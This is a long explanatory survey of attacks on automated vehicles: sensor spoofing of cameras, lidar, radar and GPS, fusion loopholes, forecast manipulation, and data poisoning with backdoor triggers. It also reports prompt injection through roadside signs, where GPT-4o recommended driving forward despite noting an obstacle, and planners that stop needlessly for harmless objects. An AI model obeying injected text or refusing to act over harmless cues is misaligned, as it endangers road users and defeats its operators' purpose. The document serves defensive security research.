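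Memory makes a sign harder to hide, because the attack must work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. Suppose there are m such moments and the attack succeeds at moment j with probability fⱼ. The researchers estimate the two overall success rates as

hiding a real sign: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

making a false sign appear: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

If an attack has a 50% chance of working at each of five moments, a conventional score would rate it at 50%. But a hiding attack that must work at all five succeeds only 3.1% of the time, while an appearing attack that needs to work at just one succeeds 96.9% of the time. Applying this estimate to measured frames lowered the calculated success rate of Eykholt and colleagues' hiding attack from 56.8% to 6.6%, even with white-box access. The rate for the hiding version of the 2019 attack fell from 87.1% to 45.1%, while the rate for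 its appearing version rose to 87.6%.

The multiplication treats the moments as independent, which they probably aren't. A pattern that fools a model now is likely to fool it again half a second later, so the formula may underestimate hiding attacks. Memory also can't explain all the results, because every attack failed on the one car that discarded detected signs immediately, while two succeeded on a car that stored them. Still, a success rate reported as a percentage of frames can be badly misleading about what the whole system will do.

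These cars offer driver assistance, so the tests don't show how a robotaxi would respond. The signs on the roof were temporary and didn't appear on any map, and the researchers found no evidence that the tested brands check the camera against another source. The tests therefore don't show how much a map would help.

### Traffic lights

A map can record where a traffic light is but not whether it is red, so Pavlitska and colleagues focused on changing the light's apparent colour. With white-box access, they placed printed patterns directly below the lights, like posters on a pole. The patterns made single detectors report the wrong colour on four collections of road images.

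The researchers then drove an automated research car on a closed test area. The attack was much harder there because the car's software combined detections from several camera views with past detections and a map. The software filtered out invented lights and treated a vanished light as "unknown". Where two lights governed the same lane, attacking only one failed because the unaffected light took precedence. At junctions with a single light, the attack made the software read red as green at medium distances, and the car kept its speed. Within about 7 metres, the output sometimes flickered between red and green. Within 2 metres it was always correct, but by then the car could no longer stop at the line.

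The largest patterns, 80 centimetres square, worked best. A passer-by would notice one that size, though perhaps without finding it suspicious. The result is a good reason to test the complete perception system instead of a detector on its own. It also shows that a defence that works at most junctions doesn't protect those without a second light.

### Lidar

A lidar measures the time t between sending a laser pulse and receiving its reflection, then calculates the distance as ct/2, where c is the speed of light. A false pulse that shifts the measured time by 100 nanoseconds therefore moves a point by about 15 metres. An attacker who moves many points can make a nonexistent object appear in the data (injection) or scatter the points of a real one so that the detector misses it (removal).

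Until 2023 nearly all research on lidar spoofing used one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, compared nine lidars, six of them newer designs. On the VLP-16 they could inject more than 6,000 false points in a shape of their choosing, enough to draw a car, but such precise control was feasible on no other sensor they tested. Most newer sensors fire at slightly unpredictable moments (timing randomisation), which scatters the false points over distances from a metre or two to more than a hundred metres. Another newer model sends its pulses in pairs with a varying gap and uses the gap to recognise its own reflections (pulse fingerprinting). Manufacturers added both features to stop lidars from interfering with each other, and the security benefit was a by-product.

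The team used its measurements to build a mathematical model of the attack, then applied the model to recorded driving scenes to see how the injected points would affect object detectors. Timing randomisation sharply reduced the success of injection for most detectors, but the size of the reduction depended on the data used to train the detector, as these results for a single detector design show.

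| Training data | Injection success without timing randomisation | Average success with timing randomisation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |

The detectors trained on the Lyft and nuScenes datasets could recognise a car from as few as ten lidar points. This helps them spot distant traffic, but it also means that a few scattered false points may be enough to make them detect a car that isn't there. An examiner who approved a lidar for its timing randomisation without checking the detector that processes its data could be wrong by a factor of ten.

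Removal was harder to stop, because Sato and colleagues found a method that needs no knowledge of the sensor's timing and so still works against sensors that randomise it. In an outdoor test on real vehicles, five cars disappeared from a detector's output for more than ten seconds. Timing randomisation lowered the success of removal by 35% on average, and fingerprinting by 63%, but fingerprinting lowered the success of injection by only 3%. No single feature protected well against both attacks. Neither attack had much effect on one newer lidar, but mainly because the team had no laser of the right wavelength, so this is weak evidence that the lidar is secure.

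#### From the laboratory to a moving car

All of this happened at short range, and aiming a laser at a small sensor on a moving car is much harder. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tried it on a private road in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, also for NDSS 2025. They attacked a car travelling at up to 60 km/h from as far as 110 metres away, while a pedestrian stood beside the lane. With a newer lidar that has timing randomisation, the detector missed the pedestrian in at least 96% of measurements until the car was 20 metres away. A car at 60 km/h needs roughly that distance to brake, not counting reaction time. With no attack, the same detector always found the pedestrian at 20 to 30 metres.

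The team also developed an attack that uses some knowledge of the sensor's timing to overcome pulse fingerprinting. At 60 km/h, it hid the pedestrian every time beyond 40 metres, but only 50% of the time at 20 to 30 metres. The detector missed the pedestrian in 51% of measurements at that closer range even without an attack, so the attack had no visible effect there unless the researchers excluded the cases the detector would have missed anyway. At 30 to 40 metres, the attack raised the miss rate from 47% to 87%.

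In a separate test, a research vehicle under attack hit an inflatable car at up to 5 km/h (the next section covers such effects on a vehicle's motion). The vehicle had an older lidar, and its software grouped points into objects with a clustering rule instead of a trained model. Removal attacks destroy the data before it reaches any model, so better training couldn't have helped.

#### Later attacks on lidar

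In *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied how electromagnetic interference, rather than lasers, could manipulate a lidar's output. A defence that checks only the incoming light may not detect the interference, since it acts on the sensor's electronics.

Other researchers have attacked localisation. Many automated vehicles work out their position by matching lidar measurements to a map, and an error of a metre can put a car in the wrong lane. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reported the first real-world spoofing attack on the self-positioning of a lidar-equipped robot over a long route. Such attacks were still difficult in places with many distinctive features, such as city streets, because the genuine points outweighed the false ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) overcame much of this difficulty by changing the false points over time. An attack like this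 can make a car miscalculate its position even when its detector works perfectly.

### Radar and satellite positioning

Automotive radar sends radio waves whose frequency rises steadily and compares each reflection with the signal it is sending at that moment. The difference in frequency gives the distance, and changes between successive reflections give the speed. Khan and colleagues describe experiments in which false radio signals created phantom obstacles, hid real vehicles or changed their apparent speed. In other experiments, ordinary-looking reflective objects produced some of these effects without a transmitter. A false speed may be especially hard to spot because the radar still reports the object's position correctly.

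Researchers have attacked radar less than cameras or lidar, and the seven radar studies in the review are too few to show that radar is safer. Most of the lidar and radar attacks assume white-box knowledge of the target, while black-box attacks mostly concern cameras.

Attacks on satellite positioning have a longer history, and *SoK* (2022), a review covering robotic vehicles generally, describes this kind of spoofing as more mature than the others. The ordinary civilian GPS signal carries no code that proves its origin, so a nearby transmitter can imitate it and shift the receiver's calculated position. Automated vehicles limit the damage by combining satellite data with motion sensors and a map. But a false position can also weaken other defences. Software that uses the car's position and the map to decide where in the camera image to look for a traffic light will look in the wrong place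 if that position is wrong. Pavlitska and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which researchers attacked traffic-light detection this way.

### Does combining sensors defeat these attacks?

Comparing data from different kinds of sensor protects an automated vehicle only if another sensor can measure the fact in question, the attack reaches only one sensor, and the fusion software detects the conflict and then relies on the right sensor. Many engineers would propose this defense against most of the attacks above, on the grounds that a sticker can't fool a radar and a laser pulse can't change a photograph.

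Lidar and radar can detect a pedestrian or a vehicle, but not the colour of a traffic light or the number on a speed limit sign. A second camera helps when a laser is aimed at the first, but not when someone has put a sticker on a sign, because both cameras will record it.

Some attacks affect several sensors at once. Khan and colleagues describe work by Zhu and colleagues in which specially made objects interfered with camera, lidar and radar together and got past the checks between them. Khan and colleagues also simulated a combined attack, with an infrared laser for the camera and false pulses for the lidar, and produced phantom objects that the fusion software accepted with high confidence. Defenders can fairly reply that a simulation leaves out the hardest part, aiming and timing both signals on a moving car. Coordinated attacks are surely harder to carry out than placing a sticker,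 but how much harder is unknown because most studies in the review used recorded data or simulation.

Even when an attack affects only one sensor, the conflict may not show. One common design, late fusion, runs a separate detector for each sensor and then matches their results. It projects the lidar's three-dimensional box onto the camera image and accepts the match if the overlap with the camera's box exceeds a threshold τ:

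IoU(Proj(b_L), b_C) > τ

IoU ("intersection over union") is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The lidar's box is b_L and the camera's is b_C. Projecting a box onto the camera image discards its distance. Suppose an attacker makes the lidar place a car at 16 metres when it is actually 20 metres away. The false box looks 25% wider and taller from the camera's position, so if the boxes share a centre, their IoU is (16/20)² = 0.64. With a threshold of 0.5, the software finds a match and accepts the wrong distance. Hallyburton and colleagues exploited this kind of ambiguity in what they call frustum attacks, which keep the camera and lidar results consistent with each other. Early fusion avoids this matching rule by combining the raw data before any detector runs, but that leaves an examiner without separate results to compare.

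When the software detects a conflict between sensors, it needs a rule for combining their reports. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of hiding a pedestrian from the camera and, independently, a 10% chance of hiding the pedestrian from the lidar. If the car brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian, the attack succeeds 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If the car brakes only when both do, the attack succeeds 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). With the same odds of faking a pedestrian in each sensor, the figures are reversed, so the rule that better protects real pedestrians also makes false alarms easier to cause. Actual fusion software weighs confidence levels instead of using an "either" or "both" rule, but the same trade-off applies.

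*SoK* (2025), a review that traces sensor attacks through to their consequences, similarly finds that removal attacks on lidar lead to a collision under certain conditions. One condition is that lidar dominates the sensor fusion. A car with three kinds of sensor may therefore depend on one of them more than its specification suggests.

Fusion is still worth having because it clearly defeats some cheap attacks. The test car's resistance to false traffic lights shows how much several sources of information can help, even when all the sensors are cameras. But adding lidar is an untested defence until someone attacks the combined system. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies, 16 of which proposed multi-sensor defences, and found no experimental evidence in those 16 that the recommended fusion could handle the attack in question.

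### Defences and their measured limits

**Adversarial training** makes attacks part of a model's education. For each training example, an algorithm looks for the most harmful permitted change, and the training then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the changed example:

min over θ of the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y)]

The expression in brackets is the evasion attack from the start of this section. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2018) reports the classic measurements, which used small photographs in ten classes and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 out of 255. An ordinary network had 95.2% accuracy on clean images and 3.5% under attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 45.8% but lowered it on clean images to 87.3%. The network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. Later methods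 have improved on these numbers but still protect mainly against the sort of change the engineers trained for, so a model hardened against faint noise may be no better at coping with a bright sticker. The later section on auditing a learned component covers which changes an examiner should permit.

**Certified bounds** use a proof instead of an experiment to guarantee that no change to a given image below a certain size can alter the model's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained these guarantees by adding random noise to many copies of an image and taking the most common answer. On a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the model's answer was both correct and certified against changes smaller than 0.5 for 49% of images.

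That size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. Turning one pixel from black to white changes its three colour values by 1 each, which gives √3, or about 1.7. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover even one fully changed pixel, let alone a sticker. Researchers have developed other certificates for patches, but each holds only up to an assumed patch size. Certificates for a model also don't help if the attacker has already removed the pedestrian from the lidar data.

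**Consistency checks** compare a result with other information the car has, such as earlier frames, a map or its own motion. One example is remembering road signs, but a false sign may then need to fool the car only briefly. Nagata and colleagues detect false positions by comparing the lidar's estimate of the car's movement with that of its inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and receive no outside signal. In their experiments, this accurately detected spoofing, including their own new attack, and reduced the resulting position error. The comparison suits localisation because the inertial sensors can measure the car's movement, but it can't help detect a pedestrian the system has missed, because the car's motion doesn't depend on whether the pedestrian is there.

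Lidar manufacturers can also strengthen the sensor. A more complicated pulse fingerprint would be harder to imitate, but it would need more pulses. Sato and colleagues point out in their road-test paper that doubling the number of pulses doubles the laser power over a given time, which may endanger people's eyes. Keeping the total power fixed and using more of it for the fingerprint would shorten the sensor's range. Timing randomisation avoids these problems but leaves removal attacks possible.

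*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) argues that earlier defences are not enough to prevent failures such as missed pedestrians. After a strong removal attack, the points are close to random noise, so software that receives only the points cannot recover the scene. The proposed method instead reconstructs the scene from the full waveform, the detailed record of returning light that the sensor normally reduces to points. A car manufacturer could use this method only if its lidar supplier makes that record available.

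## Attacks on prediction, planning and end-to-end driving

An automated vehicle can detect every object around it correctly and still make a dangerous decision. Suppose its camera, lidar and radar all correctly locate a car in the next lane of a motorway, but its prediction software wrongly forecasts that the car is about to cut in. The vehicle may then brake hard in front of the traffic behind it. The other driver may have caused that forecast on purpose, by moving in a way that misleads the software. Comparing the sensors' readings wouldn't reveal the attack, because the readings are all correct.

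Misleading a trained prediction model in this way is an evasion attack in which the other car's movements are the altered input. Planning software often consists of rules that engineers wrote, and in that case the attacker exploits the rules. An end-to-end model may have no clear boundary between perception and planning. With some of these models, the text on a sign can change how the vehicle drives.

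### Misleading a forecast

A prediction model bases its forecast on each road user's positions over the past few seconds. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when an attacker drives one of the observed cars. They calculated which small deviations from a normal path would make the forecast as wrong as possible. They kept the car's speed and acceleration within the range of recorded traffic, and its position within 1 metre of the original path. A car 1.7 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 1 metre of room on each side, so it would stay in its lane.

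The usual measure of a forecast's quality is the average displacement error:

ADE = (‖p₁ − s₁‖ + ‖p₂ − s₂‖ + … + ‖p_T − s_T‖) / T

Here pₜ is the car's predicted position at time t, sₜ is its actual position, and T is the number of time steps in the forecast. Across three prediction models and three traffic datasets, the attack raised this error by 167% on average. In 62% of attacks, the forecast shifted more than half a lane width in the direction the attacker wanted, a shift the researchers considered large enough to change the vehicle's decision.

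That figure is for a single forecast, but a vehicle makes new ones continually. When the researchers tried to keep the forecast wrong for three seconds, the share of large shifts on one dataset fell from 54% to 22%. Sustaining the attack is harder because each position of the attacker's car affects several forecasts, and the best position for one may not suit the next.

Adding map data, which the attacker's driving cannot change, reduced one model's error under attack by 31%. Accuracy on normal traffic was a poor guide to robustness. On two of the three datasets, the most accurate model did worse under attack than a simpler one that relied mainly on the last two positions.

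In one simulated case, the attack increased the sideways forecast error from 0.18 to 1.27 metres. The planning rules of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, then required a deceleration of 12 m/s², more than most cars can achieve. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the attack on the complete Apollo system in a simulator.

*AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) used a model of vehicle dynamics to keep the attacker's path realistic. The attack raised general forecast error by more than 50% and error on measures relevant to planning by 37%. In simulation, it could make an automated vehicle leave the road or hit another car.

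#### How practical is this?

An attacker using a real vehicle must plan its path in advance, partly by guessing what the surrounding traffic will do, and then drive it accurately. Khan and colleagues identify this precision as the main difficulty for such attacks. They also describe the first physical demonstration of an attack on prediction, which avoided the problem because the attacker's car was parked. Objects around the car caused lidar detection errors, which led to a false forecast, and the automated vehicle braked hard to give way to the parked car. This attack starts in perception, so a better detector might stop it.

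Keeping a model secret offers limited protection. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) notes that much of the research assumes white-box access, in which the attacker can see the model's internals, although outsiders lack such access to most driving systems. But Zhang and colleagues' black-box attacks worked about as well as their white-box ones, probably because a car's path has far fewer values to vary than an image with millions of pixels. *DTP-Attack* (2026) presents a newer black-box method.

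Defences involve a trade-off with performance in normal traffic. Zhang and colleagues smoothed the observed paths and added random disturbances to the training data, which reduced error under attack by 26% but raised error without an attack by 11%. Their detector for unusually uneven acceleration caught 88% of the attacks but also flagged 27% of normal paths. If one car in a thousand were an attacker's, the detector would raise about 300 false alarms for each attack it caught, too many for a vehicle to brake or change its plans every time.

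Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, reported a better trade-off when they combined adversarial training with extra training data made for driving. Performance improved by 46% under attack and fell by 3% on clean data. They also tested the model with a planner and found significantly fewer collisions and departures from the road.

### Planners that stop too easily

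A planner can also fail by being too careful. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched for situations in which harmless objects make an automated vehicle stop or give up a manoeuvre. They called the result a semantic denial of service because the software keeps running normally but the vehicle no longer does its job.

Any vehicle should stop for a box directly in front of it, so the researchers needed a way to tell excessive caution from ordinary caution. They wrote rules, called planning invariants, about objects that should not change a decision. For example, objects entirely outside the lane should not prevent the vehicle from following the lane. Their testing tool, PlanFuzz, then generated many traffic scenes that satisfied these rules and looked for scenes where the planner changed its decision anyway.

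Wan and colleagues tested three planners from Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system, and found nine vulnerabilities. Seven could make the vehicle stop permanently, one could prevent it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. In a simulation, Autoware stopped on a clear road because of cardboard boxes beside the lane and was still there half an hour later. Apollo waited indefinitely at an empty junction because it treated parked bicycles near the road as traffic that had arrived first. Apollo also abandoned a lane change into an empty lane because another car was following it.

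To check the first result outside a simulator, the researchers drove a car by hand past a cardboard box and a rubbish bin in a car park. They then ran Autoware on the recorded sensor data. In every frame, it detected both objects correctly and decided to stop.

These planners are conventional programs, so the researchers could trace each decision to a particular threshold. A learned planner could presumably acquire similar behavior from cautious training data, but an examiner would find no such threshold in it. The invariants would still be useful, because they only concern what the vehicle should do.

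### Security flaw or design choice?

Only one of the nine vulnerabilities looks like a programming mistake. The other eight come from cautious settings that a manufacturer could reasonably defend as design choices. Engineers chose wide margins to avoid hitting people, and a car that stops for a cardboard box has not injured anyone. Wan and colleagues themselves warn that smaller margins might compromise safety.

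But stopping isn't always safe. An emergency stop on a motorway exit can cause a rear-end collision, and a stationary car outside a fire station can delay a fire engine. UNECE's definition of risk also includes harm to an organisation, so a robotaxi company whose cars anyone can immobilise with some rubbish clearly has a vulnerability, even if it chose every setting deliberately.

The individual cases also differ in whether the vehicle's caution protects anyone. Autoware kept 1.2 metres between the vehicle and any obstacle, so a vehicle 2 metres wide would need 4.4 metres of clear space to pass between objects on both sides. Even a typical motorway lane is only about 3.6 metres wide. Wan and colleagues suggest a margin that shrinks at low speed as a possible direction, which could let the car creep past. Such a margin would be difficult to design well, so this case is a real trade-off between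 safety and availability (the vehicle's ability to provide its service). But waiting for a parked bicycle protects nobody and results from a wrong judgement about the bicycle, so a manufacturer should treat it as a flaw.

A vehicle may get stuck without any attacker. Wan and colleagues cite a video in which traffic cones delayed a Waymo car for more than ten minutes, although they weren't blocking its path. The display inside the car showed the cones correctly, so the researchers suspected the planner, but Waymo had not published the cause. An attacker can choose when to cause such a failure but has less choice of where, since Khan and colleagues note that attacks of this type depend heavily on particular maps, traffic rules and planner settings.

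### Driving models that read signs

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. A vision-language-action model also outputs a trajectory. Developers hope the general knowledge in these models will help vehicles handle rare situations, such as a road worker holding up a handwritten sign. But a model that can follow such a sign might also follow one written by an attacker.

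Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this with signs carrying readable instructions. They used two general-purpose models with no special training for driving, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5 8B. In one test, the models chose a driving action using DriveLM, a method in which they answer a series of questions about images from six cameras. In another, the researchers printed the signs and photographed them with a small robotic car's camera. A second robot blocked the car's path, so the correct command was to stop.

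The table shows how often each model gave the command the attacker wanted when tested on street images the researchers had not used to design the signs.

| Test | Model | No attack | With the sign |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Street images | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| Street images | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, sign on the robot ahead | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robotic car, sign on the robot ahead | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
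| Robotic car, sign to one side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robotic car, sign to one side | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL gave the wrong command in a third of the street images even without a sign, so the attack added only about 18 percentage points on those images. GPT-4o did much better without an attack but much worse with one. Burbano and colleagues attribute the attack's higher success rate against GPT-4o on new images to the model's better text recognition. A model that reads text better may therefore be easier to attack this way, whereas the stop-sign attacks in the previous section worked by making the model misread the sign.

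In one case, GPT-4o noted in its written explanation that a robot was ahead and that moving forward could cause a collision, but it still recommended moving forward because the sign suggested that this was safe. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so bystanders might not understand an instruction meant for the car.

Security researchers call this type of attack prompt injection, in which a model treats text in its data as an instruction. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) notes that models differ substantially in how vulnerable they are to text in images. Text can also mislead a model without giving it a command. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text in the scene lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

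These results don't show that a sign could take over a commercial robotaxi. The models were general-purpose, GPT-4o is now old, and most of the tests used still images and simple commands such as "stop". A robotaxi may also have a separate safety check that prevents it from driving into an obstacle, whatever its language model outputs.

The obvious defences have drawbacks. A car that ignored all unfamiliar text would also ignore a road worker's sign, and it cannot authenticate a sign held by a stranger. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the system must judge whether an instruction is appropriate in the situation. That seems right, but testing this judgement is much harder than testing whether a filter blocks certain words.

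#### Advertisements that change the advice

Attackers may be able to use visual patterns instead of words. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) placed adversarial patterns on roadside advertising in the driving simulator CARLA. They tested three vision-language driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, using one forward-facing camera. The two scenarios were a pedestrian crossing the road ahead and a motorway with a concrete barrier to the car's right.

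The models gave the unsafe advice the attacker wanted, such as accelerating towards the pedestrian, in 73.5% to 76% of frames. Without the patterns, they gave inappropriate advice in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames. Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian in 92% of frames normally and 21% under attack, which means that much of the problem was still perception.

LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian more often, in 48% of frames under attack, but it gave unsafe advice in 68% of frames in the same scenario, so it did both in at least 16% of frames. The researchers counted mentions by searching for keywords, which is a rough method, but the overlap suggests that the model sometimes detected the danger and still recommended driving into it.

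The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes JackZebra, an attack that uses patterns on the attacker's vehicle to steer an automated vehicle to a destination the attacker has chosen. A system that checks only for collisions could miss this attack, because each turn along the way might be safe.

#### Corrupted instructions and unreliable reasons

*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) attacked the text input of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, which are vision-language-action models that write out reasons before producing a trajectory. The researchers introduced misspellings, odd capital letters and scrambled words into the text instructions, as a faulty speech-recognition system might, and left the camera images unchanged.

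On recorded scenes, where the attacker could try many versions of the text, the attack substantially changed the stated reasoning of Alpamayo 1 in 84% of cases and of Alpamayo 1.5 in 42%. It made the trajectory significantly worse in only 34% and 12% of cases, respectively. The two effects were weakly related, and each sometimes occurred without the other. An examiner therefore can't assume that a sensible written explanation means the trajectory is safe.

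A simple program that corrected the text before it reached the model cut the attack's success rate against Alpamayo 1's reasoning from 84% to 43%. This correction would not help against an altered scene. Clean text with malicious instructions had little effect on either model, which is encouraging, but the researchers did not test signs in the camera images.

Some attacks also lengthened the reasoning. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that response time rose almost in proportion to the length of the text. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in each extra second. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies how text in a robot's surroundings can cause such delays, so an attacker may not need access to the text input.

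### From a component's error to the vehicle's motion

Most of the percentages so far describe wrong outputs, such as bad forecasts or unsafe advice. An attack's system-level effect is what it does to the motion of the whole vehicle, such as causing a collision or making the vehicle drive past a stop line. To measure this effect, researchers need a closed-loop test, in which the software's commands move the vehicle and so change what its sensors receive next. A test on recorded images is open-loop, because the recording stays the same whatever the software decides.

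Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how far an attack's effect on detection can differ from its effect on driving. They reproduced published stop-sign attacks in five combinations of attack and detector, printed the signs, and filmed them outdoors from 45 metres down to 4 to get a detection rate for each distance. They then ran a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software, randomly removing detections of the sign to match the measured rates. The car drove at 25 to 35 mph, with ten runs for each combination and speed.

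The most successful attack hid the sign from its detector 71% of the time, averaged over all distances, but none of the five attacks made the car cross the stop line. They worked mostly at long range, and the software had already found the sign by the time the car had to brake. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and one of the detectors found the attacked sign in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 metres.

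Only about 5 percentage points of the 71% came from the attack itself. That detector couldn't find even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, and averaged over the same distances, it missed the unaltered sign about 66% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances that matter for braking, and the average violation rate rose from zero to around 70%. A modest change in a component's score can greatly change the car's behavior. For the attack that had scored 71%, the component success rate rose by only 17 points, to 88%, but the violation rate at 25 mph rose from 0% to 100%.

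The result of zero violations applies to particular stop-sign attacks on a particular system. With other settings for tracking and braking, one of the original attacks caused violations in 18% of runs on average, and in half of runs under one of those settings. An earlier attack that used a patterned T-shirt to hide a pedestrian led to collisions in 47% of runs, and its redesigned version did so in 82%.

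### A sign missed in 80% of frames

Suppose an attack makes a detector miss a stop sign in 80% of frames, and the car receives 20 frames before the last point at which it can brake in time. If any three correct frames are enough for the car to accept the sign, the attack succeeds only when there are two or fewer. If each frame is independent of the others, the probability of this is

0.8²⁰ + 20 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹ + 190 × 0.2² × 0.8¹⁸ ≈ 0.21

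The three terms are the chances of exactly zero, one and two correct frames. The car would stop 79% of the time, even though its detector fails 80% of the time.

But errors in consecutive frames are rarely independent. In the extreme case, all 20 frames are right or all 20 are wrong, and the attack succeeds 80% of the time. In an intermediate case, the frames form four independent groups of five, and each group is entirely right or entirely wrong. One correct group is enough to stop the attack, so it succeeds with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

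The rule for accepting a sign matters too. According to Wang and colleagues, Apollo's tracking settings require four detections in a row.

| Relationship between frames | Attack success if any 3 correct frames suffice | Attack success if the car needs 4 in a row |
|---|---:|---:|
| All independent | 21% | 98% |
| Four groups of five | 41% | 41% |
| All the same | 80% | 80% |

Under the stricter rule, independent errors are the worst case for the car, because scattered correct frames rarely form a run of four. A car with the same 80% miss rate could therefore be anywhere from mostly safe to nearly always failing to stop. An examiner who receives only the miss rate would need the sequence of errors and the tracking rule before drawing any conclusion.

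This also affects how to interpret Wang and colleagues' result of zero. Their simulation removed detections independently at random. Once the tracker has found a sign, it discards the sign only after several misses in a row, six in one of the settings they tested. If the detector misses 10% of frames independently, the chance of missing all of any given six frames is one in a million. If misses tend to cluster, that chance could be far higher, and an attack that seemed harmless in the simulation might work on the road.

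In the advertising experiment, Fernandez and colleagues found that unsafe advice lasted six to eight consecutive frames on average, with half a second between frames. Software that waited for three to five frames to agree would therefore have accepted the wrong advice. They ran their scenarios in a closed-loop simulator, but they measured the models' advice and did not report a collision rate.

### When the closed loop makes an attack worse

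Although tests on recorded data appeared to exaggerate the danger in the stop-sign experiments, they can also understate it. In the *CHAI* study, a sign on an unsafe rooftop changed GPT-4o's choice of landing site in 73% of still images. In a closed-loop drone simulation, the sign diverted the landing in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose the safe roof.

The corrupted text caused a significant trajectory error for Alpamayo 1 in 34% of recorded scenes, even though the attacker could try many versions. In a closed-loop simulation of 50 driving clips, with one random corruption at each step, the car deviated significantly in 72% of clips. The corresponding rates for Alpamayo 1.5 were 12% and 48%. The two tests define success differently, so their rates are only roughly comparable.

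A likely reason for the difference is that trajectory errors can build on each other. A car approaching a stop sign has many chances to detect it, so a few correct frames may make up for many wrong ones. A trajectory error, however, puts the car in a slightly wrong position, and the next decision starts from there.

A deviation from the original trajectory does not necessarily cause a collision. Teymoorianfard and colleagues checked whether the predicted trajectories would have hit anything in the recorded scenes. When the attack changed Alpamayo 1's overall reasoning, the collision rate was 7.7%, slightly lower than the 8.6% in the same scenes without an attack. For Alpamayo 1.5, successful attacks on reasoning were rarer but raised the collision rate more consistently. The researchers suggest that this model's additional training with reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) made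 it harder to disturb but more likely to fail dangerously once an attack succeeded.

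## Poisoned training data, hidden triggers and stolen models

The attacks described so far manipulate a trained model's inputs while the car is driving. An attacker with access to the training data or process can change the model itself, months before anyone installs it in a car. Attackers may also copy a finished model and use the copy to prepare other attacks.

### Two kinds of poisoning

Training searches for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on a set of examples. If an attacker controls a share r of the examples, the training minimises

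(1 − r) × [average of L(f(x; θ), y)] + r × [average of L(f(x′; θ), y*)]

The first average covers the clean examples. The second covers the poisoned ones, where x′ is an altered input and y* is the label that comes with it.

Some attackers only want to make the model worse. They might attach wrong labels to many ordinary images, so that no θ fits both the correctly labeled and the mislabeled data well. The manufacturer will probably notice, because the model will also make mistakes on ordinary test images. Fernández Llorca and colleagues think such a model is unlikely to reach production.

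To plant a backdoor, the attacker puts the same trigger in every poisoned example. A large network can then learn to answer correctly when the trigger is absent and give the attacker's answer when it is present. An ordinary test set contains few triggers or none. If one test image in 100,000 contained the trigger, even a backdoor that always worked would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.001 percentage points.

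### Where an attacker could act

Vehicles that collect training data record whatever is on the road, so an attacker may be able to poison the data without access to the manufacturer's computers. *Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026) considers an attacker who places an object on cars that these vehicles routinely pass. The cars are still labeled correctly, but the model may learn to treat the object as evidence of a car.

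Labelling contractors have more direct access. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, note that the public driving datasets nuScenes and PandaSet credit the company Scale AI for labels, while BDD100K used the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. They don't suggest that either tampered with the data. Parsons and Li doubt that false labels would get through, since manufacturers either label their data in house under tight control or review what contractors deliver. Their doubt is reasonable for crude mislabelling, but a reviewer who checks a sample can easily miss 20 bad images among thousands, and 20 were enough in the lane experiment below.

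A manufacturer may also start from another company's pretrained model. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues consider it impractical for any organisation to fully vet all its outside data and models. Dede and colleagues recommend checking data and models repeatedly throughout their life and including third-party providers in security policies.

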